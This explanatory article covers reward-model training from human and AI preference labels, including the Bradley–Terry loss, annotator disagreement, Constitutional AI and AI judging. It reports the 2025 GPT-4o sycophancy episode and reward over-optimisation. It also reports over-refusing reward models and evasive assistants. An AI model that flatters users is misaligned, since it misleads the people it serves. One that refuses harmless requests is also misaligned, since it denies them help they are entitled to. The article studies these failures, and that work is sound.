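# Training reward models on human, AI and mixed preference labels, and scaling the training signal with compute

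## What is a reward model, and how is it trained?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number scoring how good the answer is. Developers train it on preference labels, each of which records which of two answers to the same prompt a judge found better. After training, it can stand in for the judge and score answers the judge never saw.

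A reward model is mainly used in reinforcement learning, in which a system makes many attempts, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned higher rewards. The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) if people made the preference labels, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) if an AI model supplied some or all of them. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with RLHF in 2022. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes RLHF as one of several stages that now follow a language model's initial training on web text, and the one that deals mostly with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify.

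### Why developers compare answers

In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but most tasks people want a machine to do have no built-in score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. It is unclear how to write the reward for these tasks as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a rough formula often maximises the formula without doing what its owner wanted.

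Text has the same problem. Summarisation researchers did have a formula, ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a human-written one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) compared it with the judgments of human labellers. On pairs of summaries from their ordinary models, ROUGE scores matched the labellers' preferences about 57% of the time. On pairs from their improved models, the figure fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

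Developers can also work around the missing formula by having people write good answers and training the model to imitate them. This is called supervised fine-tuning, and RLHF usually begins with it. But good answers are expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there is no single correct answer to imitate. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In one of their examples, a labeller had only to pick between two models' answers to a question about who the president of South Africa is. One answered "Jacob Zuma", and the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the textbook, uses two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish.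 Neither poem is correct or incorrect, but a reader can still like one better. Where a program can check whether an answer is right, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can reward correctness directly and need no preference labels.

A judge could also rate each answer alone, say from one to ten. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Even when the scores were exact values taken from the simulator, a model trained on comparisons did much better in robotics tasks than one trained on the scores. In Atari games, neither was consistently better. According to Lambert, almost everyone in practice trains on comparisons and keeps ratings as supplementary information.

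The remaining option is to have a person judge every attempt during training. Reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so Christiano and colleagues ruled this out as too expensive. They collected human judgements on less than 1% of their system's behaviour, trained a reward model on them, and used it to score the rest.

### The pipeline, step by step

The policy is the model that developers want to improve. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action available in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the whole answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the best-known version of the pipeline in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used it at OpenAI to build InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor. They first fine-tuned GPT-3,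 a general language model, on demonstrations that people had written for about 13,000 prompts, and then carried out four more steps.

1. **Sample.** The developers give the policy a prompt and draw several answers. A language model picks each next word or word fragment at random, according to probabilities it has computed, so one prompt can yield many different answers.
2. **Label.** A judge compares the answers. OpenAI employed about 40 contractors and showed them between four and nine answers at a time to rank. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36, so each ranking produced many labels.
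3. **Train the reward model.** OpenAI took a copy of the fine-tuned language model, removed the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into next-word probabilities, and trained the copy to output one number instead. This stage used 33,000 prompts. The reward model had 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), even when the policy had 175 billion, because that saved computing power and the larger reward models could be unstable in training.
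4. **Train the policy.** The policy answers a fresh prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels at all.

Developers can repeat the process with new comparisons between the improved policy's answers, and this can matter. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their labels at the start of training, one system learned to play the video game Pong so that it avoided losing points but never scored any, so rallies went on endlessly. The early labels had taught the reward model only part of what winning involves.

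### The Bradley–Terry model and the training loss

A preference label names a winner, while a reward model has to output a number. The link between them is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write s(A) and s(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a judge prefers A as

P(A over B) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

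If the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4, the formula turns the difference of 0.8 into a 69% chance that the judge prefers A. Equal scores give a 50% chance. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

Training compares this prediction with the judge's actual choice. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the judge chose:

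loss = −ln P(chosen over rejected)

The loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, if the judge chose A, and −ln 0.31, or 1.17, if the judge chose B, which the model had given only a 31% chance. Training then nudges the parameters to raise the score of the chosen answer and lower the score of the rejected one. The strength of the nudge equals the probability the model had given the rejected answer, so it is 0.31 when the judge chose A and 0.69 when the judge chose B. Over tens of thousands of pairs, the scores settle at the values that best predict the judges' choices. Liu and colleagues note that a simple version of this is logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features.

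The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69%, so a score has no meaning by itself. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to the scores leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A score of 2 on one prompt therefore need not mark a better answer than a score of 1 on another. Developers usually fix a zero point by convention. For example, Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero.

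The formula also implies that mistakes disappear as the gap in quality grows, but a tired labeller can click the wrong button on even the easiest pair. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person had answered at random. Because every answer gets one number, the formula cannot represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert says such preferences can happen when the choices are complex.

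In InstructGPT's rankings, each answer appeared in several pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, meaning it learned the training examples too closely to do well on new ones. They solved this by training on all the pairs from one ranking together, which also took less compute because the model had to process each answer only once.

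### Soft labels

A label need not be all or nothing. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, had an AI model as the judge and recorded its verdicts as probabilities, for example 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. A label of this kind is a soft label. It enters the loss as a weighted average of the two possible outcomes:

loss = −0.6 × ln P(A over B) − 0.4 × ln P(B over A)

With the scores from the example above, the loss is 0.6 × 0.37 + 0.4 × 1.17, or about 0.69. The loss would be lowest, at 0.67, if the model predicted 60%, which takes a score gap of about 0.41. The current gap of 0.8 is too wide, so training narrows it, even though the model's prediction and the label both favor A. A hard label for A would keep widening the gap, because −ln P keeps falling as P approaches 1. Soft labels therefore carry information about how close the comparison is.

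Human labels can take the same form. Christiano and colleagues let people declare a tie, recorded it as 0.5 and 0.5, and discarded any pair that a person could not compare.

### Pairwise accuracy

The usual quick check on a reward model is its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs held back from training in which it gives the higher score to the answer the judge chose. Guessing gets 50%, and the realistic ceiling is well below 100% because judges disagree with one another. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on their labels predicted those labellers' preferences with 72.4% accuracy, and the preferences of labellers left out of training with 69.6%. Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model on summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on summaries of news articles. It agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, while labellers agreed with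 each other 66.9% of the time.

Accuracy doesn't measure how confident a reward model is. If the judge chose response A, a model that gave A a 51% chance scores the same as one that gave it 99%. Lee and colleagues also discarded confidence when they compared soft labels with human choices, rounding 0.6 and 0.4 to 1 and 0. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", since developers want a better policy and accuracy measures only how well the reward model classifies pairs.

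### Using the scores

When developers train a policy against a reward model, they rarely let it chase the score alone. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty:

reward = score − β × ln(p / p₀)

Here p is the probability the policy now gives the answer, p₀ is the probability the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer has become ten times as likely, ln(p / p₀) is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.23. The average of ln(p / p₀) over the answers the policy writes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model and is zero when the two are identical. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are more trustworthy. Too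 much training against an imperfect score leads to over-optimisation, in which the score rises while real quality stalls or falls.

The policy that best balances score against penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. For the two answers whose scores differ by 0.8, this raises the odds of A over B by a factor of 2.2 when β is 1 and by a factor of almost 3,000 when β is 0.1. A small β therefore makes the policy nearly certain to give the higher-scoring answer, even when the difference in score is modest and may be partly error.

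Reward models are also useful without any change to the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, so each answer kept takes the computing of N answers. Stiennon and colleagues used this method to compare summaries selected by their reward models with summaries selected by ROUGE. As N grew, the ROUGE selections stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower quality. The same ranking can also be used to filter training data, a use that *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists alongside policy training and choosing between finished answers.

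Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy on the same labels without a separate reward model. They rearranged the formula for the best policy so that an answer's score is β × ln(p / p₀) plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. That term cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so the difference can be used directly in the Bradley–Terry loss. Training on this loss raises the policy's probability for chosen answers relative to rejected ones. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO-based RLHF and far simpler to run. In its basic form, however, DPO learns only from pairs that already have labels, while a separate reward model can keep scoring new answers as the policy writes them. The policy's probabilities do define an implicit score, but according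 to Zhong and colleagues, such scores generally do worse as reward models than explicitly trained ones.

### Where the method came from

People had trained software agents with human ratings before 2017, mostly on small problems. That year, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied the idea to modern neural networks. Their labellers watched pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. Nobody had a reward formula for backflips, but a simulated one-legged robot learned to do them from 900 such comparisons, made in under an hour.

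Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019. Stiennon and colleagues then collected more than 64,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size that was trained only to imitate. Some of the advantage came from the models trained on feedback writing longer summaries. InstructGPT extended the approach from one task to the full range of prompts OpenAI's customers submitted. Labellers preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

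The labels in these projects came mainly from people, but the loss is calculated from two scores and a label in the same way whether a person or a program made the label. In some of their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human with a program that picked the better clip by looking up the simulator's true reward, and they used its answers in the same loss. On most of the robotics tasks, human labels were between half as efficient as the program's and equally efficient, and on one task they were better. In 2022 the AI company Anthropic trained a reward model on a mixture of human and AI labels as part of a method called Constitutional AI. Lee and colleagues at Google later trained one reward model on the human labels in a dataset and another on an AI model's labels for the same dataset, starting both from the same small language model.

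## What do human labels provide, and where do they fall short?

A human label shows which answer someone preferred, but it also depends on who the labeler was, how the developer worded the question to them and how closely they examined the answers.

### How developers collect comparisons

Developers often buy labels from vendors that recruit and manage labellers. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly batches. Buyer and vendor first agree on long written instructions. They use the early batches for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard more of the work from these than from later ones. Buyers also want labellers to compare answers from the model being trained, or a closely related one, because each model has its own writing habits.

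Stiennon and colleagues compared many Reddit summaries themselves before writing instructions for labellers. They listed the qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post down to matching its style, and told labellers there were no firm rules for trading one off against another. New labellers did a paid trial, and the researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. For each pair, the labeller first wrote down what each summary seemed to mean without seeing the post, then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers compare labellers and fire the weakest. Of the 21 labellers who answered a demographic survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and most had a university degree.

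*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent and far larger dataset, with more than 40,000 comparisons collected for the chip company NVIDIA from over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Annotators of science questions needed a relevant degree, and annotators of code needed experience as software engineers. Three to five people judged each pair independently. Each person rated one answer "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, or rejected both, and explained why in a sentence or two. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) had used the same scale for an earlier dataset and left out a tie option to stop annotators from avoiding a choice.

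How annotators use a rating scale affects the labels. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, found that some annotators averaged 2.30 out of 5 and others 3.65, and that the share of extreme scores ranged from 10% to 81%. It also found closer agreement when people compared pairs, but comparisons do not remove such habits entirely. In HelpSteer3, one vendor's annotators mostly gave clear verdicts while another's hedged. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that the vendors trained their annotators differently, though the second vendor may also have had easier prompts.

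### How often annotators agree

On the pairs that Stiennon and colleagues checked most thoroughly, labellers chose the same summary as a researcher 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Across the training data, two labellers agreed 72% of the time. This rate ranged from about 65% for the weakest labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest.

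Wang, Zeng and colleagues report much higher agreement for HelpSteer3, a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), but they calculated it after cleaning the data. For each pair, they kept the three verdicts closest to one another, and they dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. In HelpSteer2, the same cleaning raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843, and removing pairs with no clear winner raised it to 0.878. The high figure for HelpSteer3 therefore describes the labels left after cleaning, and is a poor guide to how often two people would agree on a new pair.

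Disagreement between annotators limits how accurate a reward model can be, but the agreement rate alone doesn't determine that limit. Suppose a share p of annotators prefers answer A. Two annotators picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The best possible model always picks the majority's favourite, so it agrees with a random annotator with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. If every pair of answers splits annotators 83 to 17, two annotators agree 72% of the time and the best possible model scores 83%. If annotators are unanimous on 44% of pairs and split evenly on the rest, they still agree 72% of the time, but the best possible model scores only 72%. These are the two extremes, so 72% agreement puts the ceiling somewhere between 72% and 83%. InstructGPT's reward model, which scored 72.4%, may have been at its ceiling or up to about ten points below it.

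Disagreement among raters limits the accuracy that can be expected on *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of AI-generated graphic designs with five raters per pair. A randomly chosen rater sided with the panel's majority 74.1% of the time. *TASTE* warns that accuracy above 78% on this data probably means that test answers leaked into training or that the reference labels are faulty.

Taking several votes makes each label more reliable. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority vote of three labellers, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. They usually collected only one label per pair so that they could cover more pairs. They also found that discarding low-confidence labels made the reward model worse, and that leaving out the labellers who agreed least did not help.

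A reward model can learn little about hard cases even from consistent labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of labels are wrong in HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, and 3.6% in the first HelpSteer dataset. Yet Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report that 70-billion-parameter reward models trained on either one scored no more than 60% on a set of difficult comparisons where guessing gets 50%, while a model trained on HelpSteer2 passed 80%.

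Labelers may also agree less as models improve. In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026), listeners matched the majority verdict 89% of the time on synthetic speech with obvious flaws, and 76% of the time on clean speech from commercial systems. When the researchers split the 15 listeners for each clean pair into two random halves, the halves' majorities agreed only 53% of the time. Results for speech may not carry over to text, but Stiennon and colleagues saw something similar with summaries. Their hardest pairs were two summaries from the same trained policy, which is the kind of pair people have to judge in later rounds of training.

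### Why annotators disagree

Some disagreement comes from error, or from people who have no opinion but have to answer. The clearest sign is when people contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbots' answers. It found 683 cases in which one person scored two nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of them the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

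Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 of the contradictions in which the two exchanges were identical. They judged that in 25 the person had no real preference, and in 14 the person had formed one on the spot from whatever stood out. Four looked like misreadings or confusion about the task, and only one looked like a genuine but unsettled view. These proportions describe only contradictions, so they do not show that most labels reflect no real preference. The labels were also scores, which tend to be less stable than comparisons.

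These errors did not look random, so they may not average out over more labels. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the less consistent annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower. Removing those annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Whether removing them would produce a better reward model is still untested.

Other disagreement comes from a lack of time or expertise. When Stiennon and colleagues discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Some of the increase may be politeness, but much of it probably came from one person pointing out something another had missed.

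*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models what happens when nobody points out a subtle flaw to annotators. Annotators may split evenly on a pair because the answers are equally good, or because one is much better in a way that is hard to see, such as when the other contains a subtle factual error. Xing multiplies the true difference in quality by an attention factor β before applying the Bradley–Terry formula. With a true gap of 2, an annotator has an 88% chance of choosing the better answer when β is 1, but only 55% when β is 0.1. A reward model trained on labels from the second case learns a gap of 0.2 and scores the answers as nearly equal. More labels of the same kind cannot correct this error, because they depend only on the product of β and the true gap. Even identifying the better answer takes about 100 times as many labels when β is a tenth as large.

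Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking. Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and most annotators choose correctly on every pair. If B's advantage over C is obvious but A's advantages over B and C are hard to notice, B beats C easily while A beats both only narrowly. The Bradley–Terry fit can then rank B above A.

Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. Giving each chatbot a single score could not fully reproduce the voting pattern, and the mismatch was larger than chance would explain. But it was small and could also have come from pooling different people and prompts. In a separate experiment on judging the angles of bars, participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the two bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Annotation platforms could therefore learn something about the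 size of a gap by recording how long people take.

The remaining disagreement reflects differences in what people want. A neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" may strike one reader as balanced and another as evasive, and neither has made a mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues add that annotators may understand the question differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Clearer instructions can resolve differences in interpretation but not in values. Both kinds of difference can pass a consistency check, since each annotator may answer the same way every time. The cleaning rule in the HelpSteer datasets drops strongly disputed pairs whatever the cause, so it removes real differences in values along with mistakes.

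### What is a label for?

Whether a disagreement is a defect depends on what the developer wants from annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles for them: extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers don't have time to judge. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because OpenAI wrote that it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences, and it selected labellers based on their agreement with those researchers. Under extension, an annotator who disagrees with the designers is wrong, and the designers can overrule them.

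When labels serve as evidence, annotators tell the designers something they don't already know, which may be a fact, such as whether an answer is true, or a community's view, such as what it finds offensive. Factual questions require experts, and agreement between them is a good sign. Questions about a community's views require a representative sample, and high agreement is not a goal because the useful result is the percentage on each side. Coyne's example is Anthropic's 2022 work on RLHF, in which crowd workers decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

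When annotators are treated as an authority, they have a right to decide, much as a small legislature does, because they are a random or representative group whose decisions the developer has agreed to respect. Screening them for agreement with the designers would defeat the purpose of letting them decide.

These accounts differ on whether an AI judge can replace annotators. Under extension, it can if it reproduces the designers' verdicts at least as faithfully as the annotators did. Under evidence, the AI judge has to be accurate, and many verdicts from one model are weaker evidence than the same number of independent verdicts, because the same mistake can affect them all. Evidence about what a community wants also has to be checked against the community at some point. Under authority, an AI judge cannot replace annotators, because a label's authority comes from who gave it. A representative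 group could still write the principles and leave an AI model to apply them, an arrangement Coyne discusses as Collective Constitutional AI.

Few projects fit a single account of the annotators' role. OpenAI's instructions asked labellers to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" but didn't say whose understanding of those words counted. Coyne suggests that such vagueness may explain some of the low agreement between annotators. He recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing the right role for annotators in each.

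### What people reward besides quality

Annotators can agree with one another and still reward the wrong thing. Length is the best-measured example here. Stiennon and colleagues found that longer summaries accounted for about a third of their largest model's advantage over a model trained only to imitate. With length held constant, people still preferred the largest model's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time, roughly five points less than without that control. Some preference for longer summaries is reasonable because they can cover more of the post, but a reward model can still learn to favor length itself.

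The order in which answers appear may also affect annotators' preferences. In HelpSteer2, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, although stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Lambert lists formatting and the opening words of an answer among the known biases. There is less evidence that a confident tone influences annotators. Xing assumes it is one of the features that hurried annotators use because they are easy to check, but he did not test this.

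People may also favour sycophantic answers, which flatter them or endorse their beliefs at the expense of the truth. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers, since that person may favour answers that match their own views. In ordinary use, the person who rates an answer is nearly always the person who asked.

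OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which it released on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April.

The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. In the post-mortem, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it concluded that the update's changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes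 over time.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the episode, recounts that some testers found the model slightly "off" before the release, though nobody had explicitly asked them to check for sycophancy. OpenAI released it anyway because users liked the new version in A/B tests, which show different versions to different groups of users. Users' immediate reactions therefore shaped both the training and the test meant to catch its mistakes. The case does not show how much of the harm came from the thumbs data alone, because OpenAI changed other things in the same update.

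### Labels from ordinary use

Users can give feedback on an answer without clicking a rating button, for example by replying "that's wrong, the function still crashes". In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on such reactions from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no clear judgement, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

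They had an AI model, gpt-oss-120b, sort users' reactions into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, with a neutral level for unclear cases. They counted engaged follow-up questions as mildly positive. They also promoted about 12,000 neutral cases that came close to a positive reaction on the same topic, and discarded the rest. This left 186,000 answers, each with one of four grades. Each grade applies to a single answer, so there were no pairs for the Bradley–Terry loss. The reward model instead learned to predict the probability that an answer's grade lies above each of the three boundaries between grades, and its score is one plus the sum of those probabilities.

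The larger of the two models, with 8 billion parameters, scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which pairs correct answers with more polished wrong ones, while the best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. It scored 86.0% on RewardBench, an older and easier test, where the leader scored 95.1%. On another test, of predicting human preferences, it scored 62.5%, two points behind the best. Peng and colleagues also used it to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when trained with a conventional reward model.

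It is hard to say how much of this comes from the labels, because Peng and colleagues built their reward models on Qwen3, a newer base model than those behind most of the competitors. The reward model did improve when they drew the same amount of data from ten times as many users, which is better evidence that feedback from a wide public helps. Their data covers only English and Chinese, and they did not test the reward model in full reinforcement learning, where a policy has more opportunity to exploit its errors.

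Users also complain when a chatbot is right to refuse them. Peng and colleagues had an AI model find these complaints, and it corrected 572 of the 186,000 labels. With the corrections, their smaller reward model scored a proper refusal above a harmful answer 90.4% of the time, up from 28.5% without them. But it also favored refusals too often when a harmless request deserved an answer, and its accuracy on those requests fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

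### When annotators use AI

The WildReward labels began with people, but an AI model interpreted them. Human and AI judgments can also mix unnoticed when a paid annotator asks a chatbot which answer is better. For HelpSteer3, Wang, Zeng and colleagues let annotators check facts with a search engine but prohibited them from using language models or copying AI-generated text, and both vendors took steps to enforce the ban. Such rules don't show how many annotators break them, and a finished label contains no record of how the annotator chose it.

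When annotators consult the same chatbot, checks on agreement could make the dataset worse. These annotators will tend to agree with one another, so their labels will look unusually reliable and survive a filter that removes outliers. The dataset would then contain the chatbot's errors, labeled as human preferences. A study that used those labels to test an AI judge would partly be comparing one AI model with another.

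## How does an AI model produce preference labels?

To get a preference label from an AI judge, a developer gives it a prompt and two answers and asks which answer is better. The developer must choose the standard the judge applies and how to turn its reply into a label. Anthropic published the first widely known method in 2022, for labelling which answer is less harmful.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless chatbot without any human labels about harm. In earlier work they had crowd workers supply these labels, but the workers rewarded evasive replies, and the resulting assistant often refused to discuss sensitive subjects. This time the researchers wrote a constitution of 16 short principles and had language models apply it.

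In the first stage, a model revises its own answers. Bai and colleagues gave prompts meant to provoke harmful answers to an assistant they had trained with RLHF only to be helpful. Asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the assistant recommended an app. The researchers then instructed it to identify what was harmful in its answer, and it wrote that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. Told to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, it advised against the hacking. They ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 prompts, drawing a principle at random for each round. People had written 42,496 of the prompts and a model had written the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers and on ordinary helpful answers.

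The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did almost as well when they revised without writing a critique first. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate pretrained model, the judge, received the conversation, one randomly chosen principle and the two answers as options (A) and (B). Under one principle, the judge had to pick the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers rescaled the judge's probabilities for (A) and (B) to add up to one and used them as a soft preference label.

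This gave them 182,831 AI-labeled comparisons for harmlessness, which they mixed with 135,296 human-labeled comparisons for helpfulness. They trained one reward model on the mixture and then trained the policy against it, as in RLHF.

Soft labels worked much better than hard ones. In a variant of the method, the judge reasoned step by step before choosing and usually named a winner in its reasoning. The probabilities that followed were therefore close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on these labels gave more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues got better results by clamping every probability to between 40% and 60%. No single label could then push the reward model towards a score gap larger than about 0.41, which corresponds to a 60% preference.

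Crowd workers then compared the finished models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters. At a given level of helpfulness, they judged the models trained on AI harmlessness labels less harmful than those trained on human labels. The models trained on AI labels were also almost never evasive. However, the test instructions favoured these models, because workers were asked to prefer an answer that explained the model's objections over an equally harmless but evasive one. The workers who produced the older human labels had no such instruction.

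With too much training, the new models became harsh with users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. With human labels, this change would have required collecting new comparisons.

### One label, step by step

Lee and colleagues used AI labelling for summaries and for helpful and harmless dialogue. Their main judge was PaLM 2 Large, a Google model trained to follow instructions, but without reinforcement learning. They labelled a pair of summaries of a Reddit post as follows.

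1. They wrote a preamble describing the task. The short version only asked which summary was better, while the detailed version defined coherence, accuracy and coverage, much like instructions for human labellers.
2. In some experiments they added worked examples, each with a post, two summaries and the preferred choice.
3. They added the post and the two summaries, and asked the judge to explain which was better. The judge wrote a short rationale.
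4. They attached the rationale to the original prompt and ended it with "Preferred Summary=". They then read off the probabilities that the judge gave to "1" and "2" as the next token (a word or word fragment).
5. They repeated the process with the summaries in the opposite order and averaged the two results.

Suppose summary A comes first, and the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.60 and "2" a probability of 0.20, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other tokens. Dividing 0.60 by the combined 0.80 gives A a share of 0.75. In the second pass A comes second, and the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.44 and "2" a probability of 0.36, so A's share is 0.45. The two shares average 0.60, so the soft label is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B.

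In this example the judge favoured whichever summary came first, but more strongly when that summary was A. Averaging the results from both orders keeps that difference and reduces the effect of the order. PaLM 2 Large chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, and the smallest PaLM 2 model did so for 56%.

### What changed agreement with people

Lee and colleagues measured how often the judge's choice matched a human label, using 3,000 to 4,000 pairs for each task. The judge's size affected agreement most. On summaries, the smallest PaLM 2 model matched the human label 62.7% of the time, the next size up 73.8%, and the largest 78.0%.

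Changes to the prompt had smaller effects, as these results for the largest judge show:

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short preamble | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short preamble, written reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Short preamble, two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Detailed preamble | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed preamble, written reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

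Having the judge write out its reasoning raised agreement by more than a percentage point on all three tasks with the short preamble, but by little or nothing with the detailed one. Examples helped only with harmlessness. On summaries, combining eight examples with the detailed preamble lowered agreement to 69.8%. Lee and colleagues suggest that the judge may already have understood the other two tasks well enough that the examples distracted it.

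Lee and colleagues also tried sampling 16 rationales per pair and averaging the resulting probabilities. This lowered agreement to between 72.8% and 76.2%, with the largest drop when they sampled most randomly. The standard procedure generates a single rationale by choosing the most probable token at each step, and they suspect that random sampling produced worse reasoning. In one of their examples, a randomly sampled rationale listed a detail as part of one summary when only the other summary contained it.

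Even small gains from a better prompt may matter. Lee and colleagues trained one policy on labels from the weakest no-example prompt in the table's summary column, and another on labels from the best prompt. People preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time, although this is a single comparison.

Lee and colleagues compared the judge's 78% agreement with human labels to the 73–77% agreement among people that Stiennon and colleagues had reported. But Lee's team had kept only the summary pairs on which the human labeller was highly confident, and these are probably easier to judge. The figures therefore don't show that the judge agreed with people more often than another person would have on the same pairs.

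### Scores for separate attributes

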